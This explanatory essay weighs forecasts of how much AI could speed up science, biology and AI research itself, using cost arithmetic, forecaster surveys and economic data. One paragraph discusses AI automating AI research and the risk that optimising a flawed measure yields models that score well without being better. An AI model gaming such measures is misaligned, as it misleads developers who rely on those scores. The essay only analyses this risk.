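Even plentiful data can mislead if people change their behaviour when a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, US unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government might have concluded that it could keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation. But once workers and companies expect prices to rise faster, they set wages and prices accordingly, and companies no longer have a reason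 to hire more people. In the 1970s, the US had high inflation and high unemployment together.

The same can happen when an organisation starts to use an AI model. Suppose a tax office's model finds that people who claim large travel expenses are often cheating, and the office begins to inspect their returns. Cheats who notice will claim something else, which will make the model less accurate. More data from before the inspections would not help, because it describes people who had no reason to avoid large travel claims.

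Researchers can try to model people's goals and expectations as well as their past behaviour, or they can test a policy on a small scale and measure the response. A trial in a few towns is slower than a simulation, and it can miss effects that appear only when a whole country adopts the policy, such as a change in wages.

### What screening could save

Simulated people are most useful for deciding which ideas to test on real ones. Suppose a health agency has 20 possible vaccination appeals and wants 400 people to read each, plus 400 who read a neutral text. Pew Research Center pays its respondents an average of $11 per survey. At that rate, the costs would be:

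| Plan | Groups | People | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 20 appeals on people | 21 | 8,400 | $92,400 |
| Simulate all 20, then test the best five on people | 6 | 2,400 | $26,400 |

Screening saves $66,000 in payments, or 71%. The full saving could be larger, since one company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (Tewari, 2026). Simulations exaggerate effects, but this doesn't matter for screening as long as they rank the appeals correctly.

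If the simulated and real effects both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.85, the best appeal will be among the five finalists about nine times in ten. But that correlation comes from many different experiments, and ranking 20 similar appeals is probably harder. With a correlation of 0.4, the best appeal would be a finalist slightly more than half the time, compared with a quarter if the agency chose five at random.

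The saving in time is smaller. If the agency can survey 1,200 people a week, screening cuts the survey from seven weeks to two. If planning, ethics approval and analysis take another 26 weeks, the project shrinks from 33 weeks to 28, making it about 1.2 times as fast. Only a final test on real people can show whether the effect exists and how large it is. In one of Park and colleagues' five experiments, real participants showed no clear effect, but simulations based on basic facts showed a significant one.

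AI predictions can also reduce the number of people needed for the final test. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies how to combine predictions with human data and divide a budget between the two. A simple approach is to predict each participant's answer from what researchers know beforehand, then compare the groups on how far their real answers differ from the predictions. This removes some of the differences between people that have nothing to do with the appeal. If predictions and answers have a correlation of r, the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about r². With the digital twins' correlation of 0.20, the reduction is only 4%.

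Park and colleagues' fuller simulations reached a correlation of about 0.64 on survey questions with ranked answers. At that correlation, the agency could recruit about 41% fewer people, or 980 fewer than its original 2,400, and cut payments by about $11,000. But Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests. Paying the remaining 1,420 people that much instead of $11 would add about $70,000. The agency would recover the cost of the interviews only if it used them in about seven studies of this size with the same people.

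## Forecasts of how much faster progress will become

Studies of single fields show how much AI has sped up particular tasks. Forecasting the pace of science as a whole requires guessing how these gains will add up and how much better AI will become. The forecasts are hard to compare because some concern biology, others concern AI itself, and others give only a date by which AI will match human experts.

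### Amodei on biology

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the best-known forecast, 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps the same definition.

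AI systems now meet one part of the definition, because they can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but they don't clearly meet the rest. The period the forecast covers may therefore not have started, and slow progress in medicine today is not evidence against the forecast.

Amodei bases the forecast on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. More intelligence may do little for a laboratory that is waiting for mice to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could hold back even very intelligent AI: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these limits to restrict progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that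 replace some animal experiments.

The figure of ten times comes from a claim about where progress in biology originates. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
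- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.
- Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, so money was not the main obstacle.
- Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others and each takes time.

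The evidence for high returns to intelligence is suggestive at best. Researchers who make one big discovery also get more money, better equipment and stronger students, which could explain why they make another. A missed opportunity is also much easier to see afterwards. And if major discoveries drive half of progress and only they become ten times as frequent, total progress speeds up by

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times.

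Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, near the slow end of the forecast. The fast end requires everything else in biology to accelerate too. Amodei expects this because he thinks the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries.

The obvious objection is that clinical trials are slow. Amodei replies that this is largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge trials to detect the benefit. Regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he expects about a year per drug to become possible. Statistical theory supports part of his argument, since a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. But the vaccine trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A larger effect would let Insilico recruit fewer patients for rentosertib's final trial, but it would not by itself shorten the 52 weeks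 of treatment. Amodei accepts that this problem is extreme for ageing, and hopes for early biological signs that a treatment is working.

People could check Amodei's forecast against health statistics such as cancer death rates, which have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. A hundred years at that rate would leave them at 13% of today's level (0.98^100). Reaching that level in ten years would take a fall of about 18% a year, which would be unmistakable in the statistics. Amodei also suggests that cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, which would take almost 150 years at the present rate.

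### Weil on science as a whole

Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's work on AI for science, made a broader but conditional forecast in February 2026. Buntz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* as saying that if AI can fit the next 25 years of science into five, the world will have the science of 2050 in 2030. Weil did not say how likely this fivefold speed-up is, or how to measure a year of science.

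The date makes the condition hard to meet. If science kept its usual pace for the first two years, the other 23 years of progress would have to happen in three years, at almost eight times the usual pace.

Weil's evidence was that GPT-5.2 had helped to solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao, who verified the solutions, described these problems as the "lowest hanging fruit". AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so that caveat is out of date there. We can infer much less from these results about sciences that depend on experiments.

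Buntz also reports that Anthropic's Claude cut the time the drug company Novo Nordisk takes to draft clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, making the task about 10,000 times faster in calendar time. But if a drug takes ten years to develop, saving ten weeks shortens development by only about 2%.

### When AI could take over AI research

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

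The argument depends on mathematicians and AI companies wanting different things. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that settles conjectures without producing good new questions gives them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Skill at attacking well-defined problems should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

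Patel also cites an assessment by METR, whose researchers spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. If AI accounted for just over half of the increase, progress without it would have been almost 1.5 times as fast as a year earlier, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If AI accounted for all of the increase, it doubled the pace. This is better evidence than staff surveys or counts of code, though it covers only one company and the kind of task that suits AI best. Patel's other figure, that OpenAI's heaviest users went from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 of AI coding work a day over one summer, measures how much they used AI, not what they got from it.

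Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI systems doing research could bring as much progress in a single year as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Patel accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow progress in AI research to produce better general learning methods, as work on translation produced the transformer. One objection is that a company must first decide what counts as a better model, and if it optimises a flawed measure, it gets a model that scores well but isn't necessarily better overall. Patel answers that AI research has many measures that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

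In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better software alone will produce something like ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed supply of chips and little new data from the real world. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50% and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

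The two agree that the difference is not huge. A one-in-five chance of an explosion by 2029 is compatible with a median of 2040, and a government that took either forecast seriously would want to prepare.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation if the return to research effort stayed at its central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. The dispute about experimental compute is over whether those two conditions would hold.

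### Surveys of forecasters

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024 (METR, 2025). The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts recent growth in computing power for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and cites an estimate of threefold a year for algorithms. Together, these rates mean that effective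 compute grows about 15-fold a year. To fit three years of progress at that rate into one year, effective compute would have to grow 3,375-fold (15³) in that year.

Most participants thought that computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. If it kept growing fivefold a year, a threefold acceleration in overall progress would require algorithms to improve 675-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about six years of algorithmic progress in one. The study's threefold acceleration is therefore close to the sixfold one that Patel expects, and participants who gave it a low probability were less sceptical of faster progress than they appear.

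When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median probability from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. Bengio and colleagues report the 18% as the forecasters' estimate without saying that it comes from the superforecasters alone. Assuming instead that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect. The experts in the study then thought the acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

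There were so few participants that one or two changing their minds could noticeably shift a median. METR describes the results, which are more than a year old, as only suggestive.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters over three years. It reports that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how soon. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of the panel from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The score is rough because the set was small and its problems change, but experts and superforecasters had also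 underestimated AI on three earlier benchmarks.

This record is a reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive earlier than such panels predict. It isn't a reason to believe one group over the other, because the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers. This record also doesn't show that forecasters underestimate how fast new medicines or materials will arrive, since progress on a benchmark doesn't require steps such as clinical trials.

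Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Advances in 2026 have already gone beyond the first scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Even in the fastest scenario, AI matches people at all intellectual work but still mostly trails them at physical tasks, so a laboratory could have unlimited analysis and still need people for work such as handling mice.

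### Whether institutions will set the pace

Some sceptics expect AI to become very capable but doubt that the world will change as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption lags decades behind invention, partly because people need to know that a technology is safe.

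Bengio and colleagues describe evidence of both fast and slow adoption of AI. Programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release, and weather forecasters adopted DeepMind's hurricane model in its first season. AI systems that match doctors at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals.

Slow adoption merely delays progress when each new product takes a long time to adopt, but it limits the long-run rate of progress when institutions can adopt only a certain number each year. Suppose researchers produce ten useful treatments a year and hospitals take five years to adopt each one. If AI raises the number to a hundred, patients wait five years and then get a hundred new treatments a year, which is the full tenfold speed-up. But if hospitals can evaluate and introduce only 20 treatments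 a year, patients get 20, and the rest join a backlog like the one of security flaws that maintainers have not yet fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as fixed. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, for instance by replacing some tests with simulations and redesigning regulators' procedures. Amodei also expects people to find ways around the obstacles, but he gives AI much of the credit for removing them, while Kapoor and colleagues expect this to take deliberate reform by people.

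### Whether more papers could mean less progress

AI might slow science down while making scientists more productive. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers has grown exponentially without a matching increase in progress. Universities reward people for publishing, and AI makes publishing much easier. It also lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand. In an earlier systematic review, Kapoor and Narayanan found more than 600 papers with errors in their use of machine learning.

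*Could AI slow science?* also argues that science adjusts badly to sudden changes in technology because it isn't a market. A company that produces more and more of something nobody needs eventually loses money, but a scientist who publishes more and more papers nobody needs may get promoted.

Extra papers could do harm by making important advances harder to find. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of which contain an important advance, and each researcher reads 200 chosen at random. The average researcher comes across ten of the advances. If AI then triples the number of papers to 3,000 and raises the number of important ones to 75, the field makes 50% more advances, but each researcher comes across only five on average. Real researchers do not choose at random, and AI can help them search, so the outcome depends on whether AI helps researchers find important papers as much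 as it helps them write papers.

The best large-scale evidence is a 2026 *Nature* study by James Evans and co-authors, which the essay *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* summarises. Scientists who use AI write many more papers, with less help from other people. Their papers are more likely to be cited, and the scientists get promoted sooner. But research that uses AI covers a narrower range of questions, concentrated on already popular topics.

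These findings are correlations, and ambitious scientists in well-funded fields may be more likely both to use AI and to publish, whatever AI contributes. But AI is a plausible cause of the narrowing, because prediction tools work best where data are plentiful, which is where many people have already worked. The narrowing would make large discoveries rarer if those tend to come from neglected questions, as Amodei's own examples suggest. It could also be harmless for a while, if AI has made some questions much easier and scientists are sensibly answering those first.

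The study can't show which is true, because neither the number of papers nor the range of topics measures progress. It was also published too early to cover the AI research systems of late 2026. These could widen the range of topics by making unpopular ideas easier to try, or narrow it further if every laboratory uses the same few models to choose what to study.

### Research or ordinary work

Other sceptics expect AI to be enormously valuable, but mostly because it will do ordinary jobs. Research employs few people compared with shops, offices, hospitals and building sites. Researchers also handle equipment, manage people and deal with surprises, so a system that can do their whole job can probably do most other jobs as well. On this view, AI will have transformed the rest of the economy by the time it can speed up the whole of research.

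The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that AI doing all cognitive work would produce a one-time increase in output of about 50% if bottlenecks are moderate. This can be compared with a case in which AI only speeds up research, and the economy's usual 1.8% growth in productivity is assumed to rise in proportion.

| Speed-up of research | Yearly growth | Time until output is 50% higher than it would have been |
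|---|---|---|
| 1.44 times | 2.6% | 52 years |
| 2.25 times | 4.1% | 19 years |
| 10 times | 18% | Under 3 years |

If AI speeds up research only modestly, automating ordinary work remains more valuable than faster research for decades, but a tenfold speed-up makes research more valuable almost immediately. The table is based on assumptions that favor research, namely that every field accelerates, discoveries reach users immediately and good ideas do not run out.

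The two sources of value are also hard to separate, because somebody has to invent machines before they can do ordinary work, and a company that automates offices can spend its earnings on more research. But the comparison shows that an AI industry could become very valuable without much acceleration in science, so high revenues alone are weak evidence for forecasts like Amodei's.

### What the economic data can show so far

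In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by US Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but most firms use it lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity growth across the economy appears small. They attribute the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June 2026.

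Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman bases these figures on a model of how spending moves through the economy and deliberately leaves out any gain in productivity, so they neither support nor contradict a forecast about research. He does see signs of higher productivity, but describes them as "debatable and not large".

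Blekhman compares the situation with the productivity paradox of the 1970s and 1980s, when companies bought many computers but productivity statistics hardly changed. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting quick results, but it also suggests that results can come later, since US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around computers.

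An acceleration in research would take years to show up in statistics. If it raised yearly growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, and growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year for other reasons, statisticians would need about six years of data to be reasonably sure that the average had changed. The delay between discovery and use adds to this wait. A drug whose discovery AI sped up in 2025 may not reach patients until the 2030s, so today's statistics mostly reflect research from before AI could do much of it.

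### Where the forecasters disagree

The forecasts differ less in their numbers than in what each number describes and what has to happen first.

| Forecast | What speeds up | What it assumes | Pace or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | Powerful AI exists | 5 to 20 times |
| Weil, quoted by Buntz | All science | AI "truly" accelerates science | 5 times |
| Patel | AI | AI matches the best AI researchers | About 6 times |
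| Chan and colleagues | AI | Full automation, steady returns and no other bottleneck | 10 times within 1.5 years |
| Erdil, quoted by Patel | AI | Better software alone is enough | 10–20% chance within three years |
| Experts in the METR pilot | AI | No condition | 20% chance of 3 times before 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same pilot | AI | No condition | 8% chance of 3 times before 2029 |

The last five forecasts concern only AI itself, so they give no direct estimate of when a new drug or alloy will arrive.

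Forecasters of AI progress disagree partly about how much of AI research AI can automate. Patel thinks AI will soon do nearly all of it, because so much of it can be scored. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with clearly checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, so evidence could settle this disagreement sooner than the others. Erdil instead doubts that a huge artificial workforce could keep making progress when limited to the same chips and data.

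Outside AI research, most of the disagreement is about bottlenecks and adoption. In the METR pilot, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimates for a threefold acceleration once both groups assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. But they remained far apart on whether the world would then change dramatically, for example by doubling its energy consumption within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each of four extreme events, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts tended to think that such fast progress would mean AI as capable as people in every area, which would transform the physical world. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers and to human intervention.

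Better AI benchmarks can't settle that second dispute. Chan and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Recording how long each step of a project takes, from start to finish, as AI improves would provide more useful evidence. If the time from a drug's first laboratory test to its approval starts to fall by years, these delays are shrinking as Amodei expects. If it stays near ten years even when discovery takes only weeks, the sceptics are right about medicine, even if AI research has become ten times faster.
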